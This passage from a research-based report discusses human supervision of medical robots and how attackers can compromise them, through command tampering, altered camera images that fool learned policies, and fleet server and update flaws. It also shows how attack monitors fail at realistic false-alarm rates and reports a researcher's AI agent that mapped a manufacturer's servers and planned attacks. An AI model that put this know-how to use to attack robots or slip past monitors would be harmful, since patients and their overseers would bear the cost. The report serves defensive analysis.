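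Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right management for a breast lesion 84.0% of the time with correct AI advice and 67.3% with wrong advice. Wrong advice harmed the diagnoses of early-stage trainees most. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback on X-ray images reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students. Participants in that study gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to be misled.

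These results apply best to robots when a surgeon approves a plan on a screen, as with the bone-milling TSolution One. That surgeon, like the radiologist, has to judge a proposal that looks finished and is usually right. The results apply less well when a supervisor watches a robot move. The supervisor may see an instrument heading for the wrong place, which is visible evidence of an error that a radiologist never gets, but has seconds to respond instead of minutes. A robot good enough for patients should also fail far less often than the AI in the mammography test, and people probably find rare errors harder to catch. According to the review for sonographers, nobody had exposed them to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so even applying results from still images to live ones is an extrapolation.

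A learned policy may make supervision harder because it gives no reason for its movements. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) note in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* that medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information to question them with. With the gallbladder robot SRT-H, a surgeon could at least check the written instruction for each task before the instrument moves.

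### Loss of skill

A supervisor also has to be able to do the work when the robot can't, and routine help from a machine could erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

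The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the data don't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

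The study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed, that the detection rate was low to begin with, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. The difference in sex between the groups strengthens the finding, because the later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would be expected to lower the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age.

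A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate.

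Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial could also have missed a loss confined to polyps under 5 mm. Like the Polish doctors, a robot's supervisor relies on the machine most days, but may have to work without it on any given day.

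Early training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of trainees who had learned with it, though the study assessed only six doctors. All of these studies concern finding lesions on a screen. Sewing an artery by hand is a different skill and might fade faster or more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes the loss of manual skill through AI in heart surgery as plausible but not yet established.

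### Taking over from a robot

Fischer and colleagues tested how clinicians share control with a robot that often fails. Eleven experts and two students guided a wire through a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries, a step in removing a clot after a stroke. They worked from a control room with live X-ray images, using six arrangements, from moving the wire by hand to leaving everything to the AI.

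The AI alone reached its target in 81% of simulated trials but only 23% of trials in the physical model. Several arrangements in which clinicians and AI shared control succeeded in 92% to 97% of trials. In one of them, the AI steered only while the clinician held down a red button. The clinician could stop it by letting go, without reaching for a separate control, but still had to notice the problem.

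Supervision clearly made up for the robot's poor performance. But the AI added little or nothing to the clinicians' success rate, since those who steered the robot themselves succeeded 95% of the time and those who moved the wire by hand always succeeded. A robot that fails in three trials out of four also keeps its supervisor alert, and mistakes in a model artery can't cause bleeding. The results show that experts can correct frequent errors when a mistake mostly wastes time, but not how fast a surgeon would react to a sudden failure after months of smooth operation.

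*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes emergency takeovers, with both real and false alarms, by 15 licensed drivers who used a da Vinci console to control a simulated car. The limited view resembles that of surgery, but the task and the people differ, so the reaction times can't be applied to surgeons.

### One supervisor for several robots

A hospital saves more time if one person oversees several robots and responds only when one requests help. Suppose six delivery robots each send two requests an hour, and each request takes three minutes to resolve. The supervisor is then busy for 36 minutes of every hour, or 60% of the time. Some requests may still have to wait, because they don't arrive at even intervals.

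The simplest model of a queue with a single server gives the average wait. Requests arrive at a rate of λ = 12 an hour, and the supervisor can handle μ = 20 an hour. The share of time the supervisor is busy is ρ = λ/μ = 0.6, and the average wait before help begins is ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.6/8 hours, or 4.5 minutes. About 40% of requests get an immediate response, so those that do have to wait take 7.5 minutes on average to reach the supervisor. The wait grows quickly as the hospital adds robots:

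| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |

With ten robots the supervisor would be busy all the time and, in this model, the queue would grow without limit.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that most take less than three minutes but a few take much longer, and that the supervisor handles them one at a time, in order, with no other duties. It also assumes that the requests come from an unlimited number of robots. In practice, a robot that is waiting for help can't send another request, and a model that allows for this gives a wait of about two minutes for six robots.

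Other assumptions are too optimistic. If a lift breaks down, several robots will request help at once, and the supervisor may also have other work. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a participant played a hospital worker who counted medicines while robots delivered them. The participant could steer a robot remotely or let it make the delivery alone. A worker in that position has to stop counting to help a robot, which adds delay and may cause a counting error.

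A robot in such a group must be able to wait safely for much longer than the average wait. A delivery robot has to pull over without blocking a bed or a fire door, and keep its medicines locked and any chilled samples cold. A robot helping to lift a patient can't freeze until someone is free. A surgical robot might hold still for a minute, but a patient with a torn vessel needs attention immediately.

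### Can better design fix this?

Defenders of supervision can reply that most of these failures come from asking a person to watch a machine and react. In a better design, the robot would pause before an irreversible step and request help when its confidence is low, and a trained person would be ready to respond.

A pause solves the problem of distance, because a robot standing still before a cut can wait for the surgeon's decision. The evidence for pauses is mostly indirect. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) reports two surgical experiments with different degrees of supervision. A simple horizontal cut went best with minimal supervision, while more complex tasks went better, but took longer, when the interface engaged the user more. That favours a few pauses at important steps over constant requests for approval. Even with a pause, automation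 bias may lead a surgeon to approve a wrong cut, just as a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion. It might help if the surgeon marked where to cut before seeing the robot's proposal, as participants in the X-ray study answered before seeing the AI's feedback.

Confidence thresholds have more direct support. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Thompson, Koe and colleagues used a research version of the da Vinci to move pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each produced a candidate movement. Changes in their disagreement from one step to the next predicted failure better than the size of the disagreement. When the change crossed a threshold, the robot signalled for a human to finish the task.

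Success rose from 47.5% to 95% across 40 trials because humans helped when the robot asked. With a threshold based on position, the robot asked for help in 23 trials. It needed help in 19 of those and would have succeeded alone in the other four. It also failed twice without asking. Adding a threshold based on rotation reduced the failures without a request to one but increased the unnecessary requests to nine.

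Thompson and colleagues account for this trade-off by looking for the threshold that minimises the number of missed failures plus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the chance that it distracts the supervisor and so causes a failure elsewhere. That chance may be small for a surgeon with one robot, but it is larger for a supervisor with six, because every false alarm makes the other robots wait. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the robot won't ask for help.

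Design can also make it easier to tell what a robot is about to do. In *Embodied Supervision* (2024), people supervising an operator had to identify which target the operator was tracking. They were faster and more accurate when they could feel the operator's commands through a joystick than when they could only see the joystick move. Some participants who could only see it said they ignored the movement or found it distracting. The experiment was not clinical, but a surgeon could in principle feel a robot start to pull in the wrong direction before the error was obvious on the screen.

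Training is the usual answer to automation bias and loss of skill. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These proposals are untested, and feeling accountable doesn't give a supervisor more time to react. Büdeyri and colleagues recommend simulated emergencies and standard protocols for undocking the robot quickly. The article on heart surgery recommends also simulating wrong prompts, device failures and disagreements between the algorithm and the surgeon's findings, and testing how well surgeons work without assistance.

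Surgical teams already rehearse for massive bleeding, when they may have to undock the robot and switch to open surgery. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (Krog, Spanager and colleagues, 2025) analysed six discussions held after such simulations. It examined how the teams reflected on their coordination, not whether practice made them faster or saved patients.

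Practice without the robot also uses up some of the time the robot was supposed to save. If a surgeon does one operation in five by hand to stay competent, the robot can save time only in the other four.

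## How medical robots can be attacked, and what has happened so far

The errors discussed so far were accidents. An attacker can cause similar errors on purpose, or make a robot unavailable when a patient needs it. There seems to be no public report of a hijacked medical robot harming a patient. Researchers have taken over a surgical robot in the laboratory and found serious flaws in robots on sale. But the attacks that made the news in 2026 hit manufacturers' own computer networks, and one attack delayed operations.

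The effect of an attack depends on which part of the system it reaches. These are examples for a surgical robot and for robots that work on a ward:

| What the attacker reaches | In an operation | On a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The arms lag, jerk or ignore the surgeon | A cart takes medicines to the wrong floor |
| Sensor readings | The screen shows an instrument where it isn't | A cart fails to detect a person in its path |
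| Learned policy | The robot clips the wrong tube although its equipment works | A humanoid hands over the wrong item |
| Fleet server | Usually nothing, unless several robots share a server | Every cart in the building stops or goes astray |
| Software updates | Limits on speed or force disappear | All the updated carts develop the same fault |
| The maker's business systems | An implant doesn't arrive and the patient has to wait | Repairs and spare parts are late |

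### False commands

A teleoperated robot needs a constant stream of commands from the surgeon's console, and an attacker who intercepts that stream can interfere with any movement. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) tested such attacks at the University of Washington on the RAVEN II, a two-armed surgical robot that 12 universities had for research and that was not approved for use on patients. Twenty engineering students steered the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard while a computer on the same network interfered.

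Bonaci and colleagues group attacks by their effect on the surgeon. In what they call intention modification, the attacker changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In intention manipulation, the attacker falsifies the feedback sent to the surgeon, such as the video, without changing the commands. In a hijacking, the attacker controls the robot, which no longer responds to the surgeon.

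Delay alone made the robot very hard to use. Three students took an average of 46 seconds to move three blocks with no added delay, and 112 seconds with a delay averaging 100 milliseconds. Across all six patterns of delay, the listed times average about 310 seconds, nearly seven times the undelayed figure, although Bonaci and colleagues report a fivefold increase. When the attack dropped commands or changed their order, the arms jerked. In a real operation, the patient would spend longer under anaesthetic, and the surgeon might have to stop using the robot.

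The researchers also altered five students' commands, for example by reversing the arms' movements or opening a gripper that should have stayed closed. Four of the five seemed to notice. All five finished the task, and they adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds even when the arms moved in reverse. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second covers 10 to 15 mm in that time. But some combinations of changes led the students to drop blocks, move the arms out of the permitted area or trigger the emergency stop. The students also knew that an attack might come, which a surgeon would not.

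Small changes in position that stayed within the robot's limits were the hardest to notice. A surgeon might blame such an error on the equipment or their own hand and carry on.

In the hijacking tests, the researchers took full control and the robot stopped responding to its operator. They could also halt the arms with a single false command, because the robot's software was designed to protect the patient by stopping the arms whenever it detected an unsafe command. They could prevent a restart by repeating the command, which made it possible to end the operation.

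Part of the problem was that the RAVEN II accepted valid commands from any source, an oversight that Bonaci and colleagues considered easy to fix. They recommended encrypting the commands and having the robot check that each one came from the surgeon's console. In their tests, encryption used about 3 megabytes of memory and no noticeable processing power, but they thought protecting the video in the same way might slow it too much. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what an attack could do to an operation, but not of how easily someone could take over a commercial robot today.

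Encrypting the connection doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the robot's computer. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues studied that case in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), also on a RAVEN II. Their software waited until the operator was steering, then altered the motor commands after the robot had checked them for safety. In some cases the arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in others the robot halted.

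No surgeon can react in a few milliseconds. The surgeon can engage the RAVEN II's brakes by lifting a foot from the pedal, which might prevent a second jump, but the first could already have torn a blood vessel. Having a human steer every movement therefore doesn't protect the patient from the first jump.

A computer can be fast enough to block a harmful command before the robot's arm moves. Alemzadeh and colleagues built a monitor to do this, using a model of the arm's mechanics to predict what each command would do. Its accuracy averaged 90%. Accuracy combines missed attacks, which could injure the patient, with false alarms, which could interrupt normal surgery.

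Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the hospital's network and reached the robot. They called such access "quite probable", citing known weaknesses in hospital networks and medical devices, but they didn't test this at a hospital. Researchers still use the same robot to study such attacks, as in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026).

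Making robots more independent would reduce some of these risks and increase others. A robot that carries out a task itself needs only an occasional order, so an attacker has fewer messages to alter, and a slow connection doesn't make the arms lag. But the robot will carry out a false order from start to finish, with no operator to notice that the arms are responding wrongly. An attacker inside the robot's computer could make the arms jump whether an operator controls the robot or it works independently.

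### False readings and altered policies

False sensor readings can lead a surgeon to injure a patient even when the robot obeys every command correctly. If the picture on the screen is old or altered, a cut that looks safe may go into an artery. Bonaci and colleagues expected such attacks to be harder to carry out, because a robot sends back so much data, but also harder to detect. They delayed the signals the robot sent back but did not test false images.

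Whether a human would notice an attack depends on what else they can see. A surgeon at a console sees inside the patient only through the robot's camera, so an altered picture could fool the surgeon as easily as it could fool an independent robot. A colleague at the bedside can see the robot's arms outside the body, but in keyhole surgery usually relies on the same camera for the view inside. A second sensor would help if its signal didn't pass through the same computer. People in a corridor can see for themselves that a delivery cart isn't slowing down and can step aside, though a frail patient may not be able to.

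A learned policy gives an attacker a target that a purely teleoperated robot doesn't have. Someone could tamper with the demonstrations used in training, change the trained network, or give it misleading images or instructions. The robot could then do the wrong thing even though its motors, cameras and network connection all passed inspection. In the gallbladder robot SRT-H, for instance, a false instruction from the upper network could cause the lower network, working normally, to move the clip applier to the wrong tube.

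Attacks are much more dangerous when a robot works independently. A policy that has learned something wrong may still move at normal speed, so a surgeon who checks a clip before it closes has a chance to catch the error, while a robot working alone would close the clip. Researchers tested attacks on surgical policies in 2026, but no such attack on a robot treating patients seems to be public.

### The server that directs a fleet

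Hospital delivery robots often take their orders from one server, making it an attractive target. In April 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of five flaws in the server for Aethon's TUG robots, which travel around hospitals by themselves. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, would have let someone without a password take control of the robots over the network, according to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. The other four scored between 7.6 and 8.2. One would have let an outsider create administrator accounts, and another exposed users' scrambled passwords.

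The severity score reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much they could then read, change or disable. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how badly the robot could hurt someone. An attacker who controlled a cart could send medicines to the wrong ward or block a corridor during an emergency. They could also drive it into a patient if they could override its obstacle detection, and CISA warned of "full control of robot functions".

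Two researchers at the security company Cynerio found the flaws and reported them. Every version of the software before Version 24 had the flaws, and hospitals had been relying on it. Aethon fixed them in Version 24, checked every site that used the server and made sure firewalls were active. CISA knew of no public attack tools for these flaws. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, repeated the warning to hospitals, and its *ICS Advisory* (2022) lists a TechCrunch article whose headline puts the robots in "hundreds of hospitals".

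The robots' independence makes this kind of attack harder to notice, because nobody walks beside a TUG and only the server keeps track of where it should be going. If an attacker controls the server, the screen that staff use to follow the robots may be wrong too. A porter beside each cart would notice a wrong turn at once, but would defeat the purpose of the robot. It is more practical to give each cart its own protection, such as a speed limit and obstacle detection that the server can't switch off, and a locked drawer that opens only for the right member of staff. A person in the corridor could then stop a hijacked cart by standing in its way.

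### Software updates and the Unitree G1

An attacker who can send a robot a false update can change anything its software controls, including its safety limits. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found signs of this weakness in the Unitree G1 humanoid after taking one apart, copying its files and watching its network traffic. He reports that the system does not verify update packages, which could let an attacker install malicious software. He works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

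The robot also maintained connections to outside servers and sent them data about itself without asking for the user's consent. The report's summary lists sound, images and location among the data, while its conclusions list battery readings, motor positions and similar technical information. The difference matters in a hospital because sound and images would include patients, who could lose their privacy even if the robot worked perfectly.

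Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B overall. He credited it with several layers of defence, but criticised its use of fixed encryption keys, which made it possible to decrypt its configuration files away from the robot. He also found that users could not turn off the data connections. The grade is his own and doesn't come from an established hospital standard.

The G1 appears to be the model that the UC San Diego surgeons used on pigs. Liang and colleagues name the G1 in their bench tests and user studies, but in describing the pig operations they write only "humanoid". Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, used a teleoperated G1 to hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses.

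The 2025 assessment does not show that anyone could have hijacked those operations. It did not examine either surgical setup, and a laboratory can disconnect a robot from the internet or replace parts of its software. But a hospital that buys a general-purpose humanoid because it is cheap also gets the maker's data connections and update system. The hospital would have to remove or secure them, and that cost belongs in any comparison with a conventional surgical robot.

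AI has also made some of an attacker's work easier to automate. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the G1. The agent mapped the manufacturer's servers and planned attacks on them, but a server rejected its first attempt to connect.

Slow fixes may be a bigger problem than any single flaw. Mayoral-Vilches reports that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots by 2020, and that flaws often go unfixed for several years because makers are slow to respond. Aethon responded much better to the TUG flaws.

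A robot's independence makes little difference to whether a false update can reach it. Even a teleoperated arm has software that scales the surgeon's movements and limits the arm's force, and an update could change both. Testing updates in advance is a better defence than watching the robot continuously, because the change happens before the operation begins. The hospital can check who issued an update, install it on one robot and test that robot before using it on a patient.

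### The 2026 attacks on manufacturers

Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility for a cyberattack on 11 March 2026 against Stryker, the maker of the Mako robot. Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death* reports that the attackers remotely erased data from many employees' laptops and phones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Boston Scientific Suffers Global Disruption After Cyber Incident*, they did this through Intune, a Microsoft product that companies use to manage staff devices. This may explain why Stryker found no malware. The attack resembles what the TUG flaws made possible, because in both cases one central system gives access to all the devices it manages.

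Stryker said in a statement the next day that the incident was confined to its internal Microsoft systems and that its connected products were safe to use. WKFR's *Stryker Faces Cyber Attack From Iranian Hackers, Affecting Operations In Portage* (2026) reproduces the statement. Stryker named the Mako among the products it called safe, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İran'dan ABD'li şirkete siber saldırı*. But the company could not process orders, manufacture or ship normally. Electronic ordering and shipping were still offline more than five days later, as Financial Express' *US medical firm Stryker says its ‘products are safe to use’* (2026) reported, and sales representatives were taking orders by hand.

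Hospitals then had to postpone some operations that depended on Stryker's "personalized inventory". A company spokesperson said that Stryker had temporarily been unable to deliver these supplies, according to CNA's *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters story from 18 March. Stryker confirmed on 19 March that shipping delays had forced hospitals to reschedule some operations planned for that week.

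*Cyberattack on Stryker causes hospital operation delays* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites Bloomberg for the claim that hospitals had difficulty using Stryker equipment, including surgical robots. This contradicts Stryker's assurance that no product was affected, which the company had a strong interest in giving. However, the Reuters summary of Bloomberg's reporting mentions only missing supplies, so UNN may have mistaken a supply shortage for a fault in the robots. The delays don't disprove Stryker's assurance, because a missing implant can delay an operation even when the robot works.

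Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, reported a smaller attack the following week. Intruders had tricked some employees with fake messages and obtained customers' business and contact details, along with employee and company data. Intuitive said its surgical robots were secure and separate from its business network. The attack apparently did not affect operations, but the customer details could help someone write a convincing fake message to a hospital.

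The attack on Boston Scientific shows how much disruption is possible without touching a device. The company, which makes products for heart care, endoscopy and urology, detected the intrusion on 25 August. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Boston Scientific cyber attack so far* (2026) quotes a regulatory filing in which the company warned of continuing problems processing and shipping orders. The attack also disrupted manufacturing. Two weeks after the attack, Mahatole's *Boston Scientific says unlikely to meet 2026 sales, profit forecast after cyberattack* (2026) reported that most factories had resumed work and that the main distribution centres were shipping at normal levels or above. The company still expected to miss its quarterly and annual sales and profit forecasts.

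Infosecurity Magazine lists incidents at three other medical companies in the same year. Medtronic, which makes the Hugo surgical robot, had a data breach in April, iRhythm had an incident in June, and Abbott had one in July. None of these accounts describes anyone taking control of a robot.

### Hijacked and unavailable robots

A hijacked robot is dangerous while it moves, so the first step is to stop it. If an attack has already stopped the robot, the hospital needs another way to do the work. Researchers caused both problems in the RAVEN II experiments, where they could steer the arms or prevent them from restarting. A stop button would not help with an attack like the one on Stryker, which made supplies unavailable.

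Stopping a hijacked robot also makes it unavailable. That is a good trade-off for a delivery cart, but if a surgical robot is stopped mid-operation, the team has to finish by hand. If the attack comes before the operation, the patient has to wait, which is usually safe for someone with a worn knee but not for someone with a torn artery.

A robot's independence affects how well the hospital copes when the robot is unavailable, though it doesn't determine whether the robot's supplies arrive. A surgeon who steers a da Vinci is already in the room and may be able to operate without it. A hospital that has replaced its night porters with delivery carts has nobody to send when the carts stop. Independent robots save time in normal conditions, but relying on them can make an attack worse unless the hospital keeps enough staff to do urgent work without them.

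Harm from ordinary faults is better documented than harm from hijacking. In the same week that Intuitive disclosed its data breach, Fierce Biotech reported that the company was recalling staples for the da Vinci. Some had failed to close blood vessels properly, and Intuitive had linked the problem to four serious injuries and one death. Attacks may not remain the smaller danger, though, because an attack on a shared server or update could affect many robots on the same day, while faulty staples harm patients one at a time.

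The lack of known injuries from hijacking is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey by Surve and colleagues that found no major public cyberattack on humanoids, but there were few humanoids in use to attack. Alemzadeh and colleagues warned that if an attacker made a robot's arm jump, the movement would be hard to distinguish from a mechanical fault or a human mistake. A hospital would probably report it as a malfunction, and investigators might never discover the attack unless the robot kept a record of its commands that an intruder couldn't alter.

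## Whether the risk of attack favours human supervision

A surgeon or nurse might recognise an attack that a robot's software misses, so the risk of hacking seems a good reason to keep one in charge. Security agencies give similar advice about other machinery. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries tell operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's control of physical equipment without a human in the loop. Their stated reasons are safety and delays in the AI's response, and they don't claim that a human would catch an intruder in time. For medical robots, the security argument needs five premises:

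1. Attackers can compromise medical robots.
2. A compromised robot does more harm the more it may do alone.
3. A supervising clinician would notice the attack in time.
4. The clinician could stop the robot by a route the attacker doesn't control.
5. Keeping the clinician doesn't give attackers a comparable new way in.

Attackers can compromise some robots, as the experiments on the RAVEN II and the flaws in the TUG server showed. Sabouri's (2026) survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, describes another flaw, in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. It could give an intruder full control, and one infected robot might infect others nearby. But a surgical arm that a surgeon steers also runs on software, so the possibility of an attack is a reason to protect both supervised and independent robots. The case for supervision therefore depends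 on the other four premises.

### What independence adds to an attack

The harm from an attack is roughly the damage a robot does each second, times the number of seconds until someone stops it, times the number of robots affected. Letting robots work independently mostly increases the time and the number of robots affected. Suppose an intruder sends a delivery cart down the wrong corridor. A porter walking beside it might stop it within 5 seconds, while staff might need 5 minutes to find a cart that travels alone. If the same server directs 20 carts, all of them could go astray at once. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly controls equipment, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

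The damage a robot can do per second depends on its strength, its speed and what it is touching. An intruder who controls the motors can ignore any rule about what the robot may do without approval, so a teleoperated arm with a blade becomes as dangerous as an independent one.

The robot's permissions matter more when the attacker can only send false orders or false readings. If a surgeon has to press a separately wired button before each cut, a false order can bring the blade to the tissue but can't make it cut. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues explain in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* that false readings are a particular problem for independent robots. The controller may respond to a false joint position by correcting an error that doesn't exist, which moves the robot with no surgeon watching.

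### How quickly people notice

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested attacks on learned policies that controlled a research version of the da Vinci. The attacks changed the camera images the policies received but sent the robot no commands. One of the researchers, Ken Goldberg, favours close supervision of such robots.

The robot worked on phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for tissue. It did two tasks: putting a piece of foam in a container, as if removing dead tissue from a wound, and pushing a needle through a soft phantom with a raised wound. The researchers ran 620 trials with three types of policy. On average, the attacks reduced the success rate from about 72% to about 11%, a fall of 61 percentage points. Random image noise had little effect, so the attacks did more than make the picture worse.

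Two types of policy tended to fail by overshooting abruptly, while the third moved smoothly but drifted until it missed the foam or placed the needle badly. A supervisor might see an abrupt movement at once but have no time to prevent it, whereas a smooth drift leaves more time but is harder to recognise.

To find out how long an attack would go unnoticed, the researchers showed recordings of the foam task to nine students from their laboratory. The students pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. The researchers also measured how far the instrument strayed from the path it followed without an attack:

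| Attack | Average time to notice | Average deviation | Time to stray 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed fastest | 1.8 seconds | 12.1 mm | 0.15 seconds |
| Noticed second | 5.2 seconds | 43.4 mm | 0.12 seconds |
| Noticed last | 6.3 seconds | 11.7 mm | 0.54 seconds |

The values in the last column are calculated by assuming that the deviation grew steadily until the student pressed the key. Zhang and colleagues use 1 mm as the largest acceptable deviation in surgery. To keep the deviation within that limit, a supervisor would have at most about half a second to notice the attack and stop the robot. Most people take about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal they expect.

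The students noticed one attack quickly because it visibly slowed the video. With the other two, they tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed the foam. In an operation, an attack noticed that late would often have already injured the patient.

This was an informal test with only 27 trials, and no surgeons took part. A surgeon who knows what the next movement should look like might notice a wrong one sooner. But the researchers had told the students to look for odd behaviour, and a surgeon who has supervised hundreds of normal operations may be less alert than they were. The students only watched recordings, so the test didn't measure how long they would have taken to stop a robot.

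The researchers also assumed that the attacker could change the video and knew details of the policy, such as its training data or internal settings. Jin and colleagues call the study theoretical for this reason. They also point out that developers increasingly publish their policies, and some attacks prepared against one type of policy worked on another. A hospital could make an attack harder by keeping its policy secret, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

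People who steer a robot may notice an attack sooner than people who only watch. When Bonaci and colleagues altered the commands of students steering the RAVEN II, most of the students noticed and adapted within 1.5 seconds. They could compare the arms' movements with what their own hands had just done, while an observer has to know what the robot was supposed to do. The two experiments used different tasks and attacks, so the times aren't directly comparable.

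A supervisor who notices an attack after several seconds can still prevent a lot of harm. An instrument that strays 12 mm through empty space injures nobody, and stopping it there prevents any injury it would have caused next.

### Automatic alarms

A computer can check for attacks much faster than a person can, and Zhang and colleagues measured how small a deviation one could detect. They used public recordings from the RAVEN II that contain the robot's own readings and more precise measurements from external sensors. All the recordings came from normal use, so the researchers added artificial deviations. A neural network then scored the joint positions and motor forces in each 0.227-second period, with a higher score meaning an attack was more likely.

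The detection limit was the smallest deviation at which the monitor would score an altered period higher than a normal one 90% of the time. For false joint positions, the limit was 0.142 mm for a sudden jump, 1.300 mm for a steady drift and 0.031 mm for random jitter. The monitor could therefore distinguish jumps and jitter from normal periods well below the 1 mm tolerance, but drift only above it.

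None of these limits held once the researchers fixed an acceptable rate of false alarms. The 90% figure comes from comparing pairs of periods, which doesn't require an alarm threshold, but a hospital monitor needs one. Suppose 1% of normal periods score higher than every altered period, and the other 99% score lower. The altered period then scores higher in 99% of the comparisons. But if the hospital accepts false alarms in only 0.1% of normal periods, it has to set the threshold above nearly all of that high-scoring 1%, and the monitor misses every attack.

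The acceptable false-alarm rate has to be very low because the monitor makes about 15,850 checks an hour. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 16 false alarms an hour, or one every four minutes. Reducing that to one in ten hours would require a rate of about 0.0006%. False alarms might come in clusters, which would mean fewer separate interruptions, but each cluster could still stop an operation.

CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose that attackers target one operation in 10,000, that each operation lasts an hour, and that the monitor never misses an attack. At 16 false alarms an hour, staff would get about 160,000 false alarms for every attack. Even with one false alarm every ten hours, they would get 1,000. Surgeons would probably start to ignore the alarm. If the alarm stopped the robot automatically, it would interrupt far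 more operations than attacks would.

Normal wear can also look like an attack. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position as a cable stretched. The rapid checks missed the drift because it was tiny within each period. A slower check, run about once an hour with an external sensor, could distinguish a false reading from a stretched cable at 0.65 mm. A hospital would therefore need both kinds of check, and the slow one might not raise an alarm until the operation was over.

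Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future monitor could detect an attack earlier by predicting movements. They estimate that it would gain a few hundredths of a second for gradual attacks and nothing for sudden ones. That is too short for a surgeon to react, but an automatic lock could use the warning. The benefit would be greatest for an independent robot, because no surgeon is watching for what the monitor misses. However, the recordings all come from teleoperation, so the monitor has not been tested on independent robots.

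Making the policy itself more resistant to attack has so far reduced its performance. Jin and colleagues retrained one policy to resist their attacks, and its success rate on the foam task without any attack fell from 90% to 30%. Under attack, the retrained policy succeeded in at most 30% of trials.

### A stop that works during an attack

A supervisor who notices an attack needs a stop that the attacker can't block or misuse. The RAVEN II's software stop didn't meet this requirement, because Bonaci and colleagues could trigger it and keep the robot halted. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) points out that engineers can also hard-wire an emergency stop. A false message can't trigger a hard-wired stop.

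Cutting the power doesn't make every part of a robot safe. On each arm of the RAVEN II, the three motors that position the instrument have brakes that engage when the power fails. The other four motors, which turn, bend and close the instrument, apparently have none. If the power is cut, the brakes should keep the arm from dropping, but the instrument might lose its grip on a needle or a piece of tissue.

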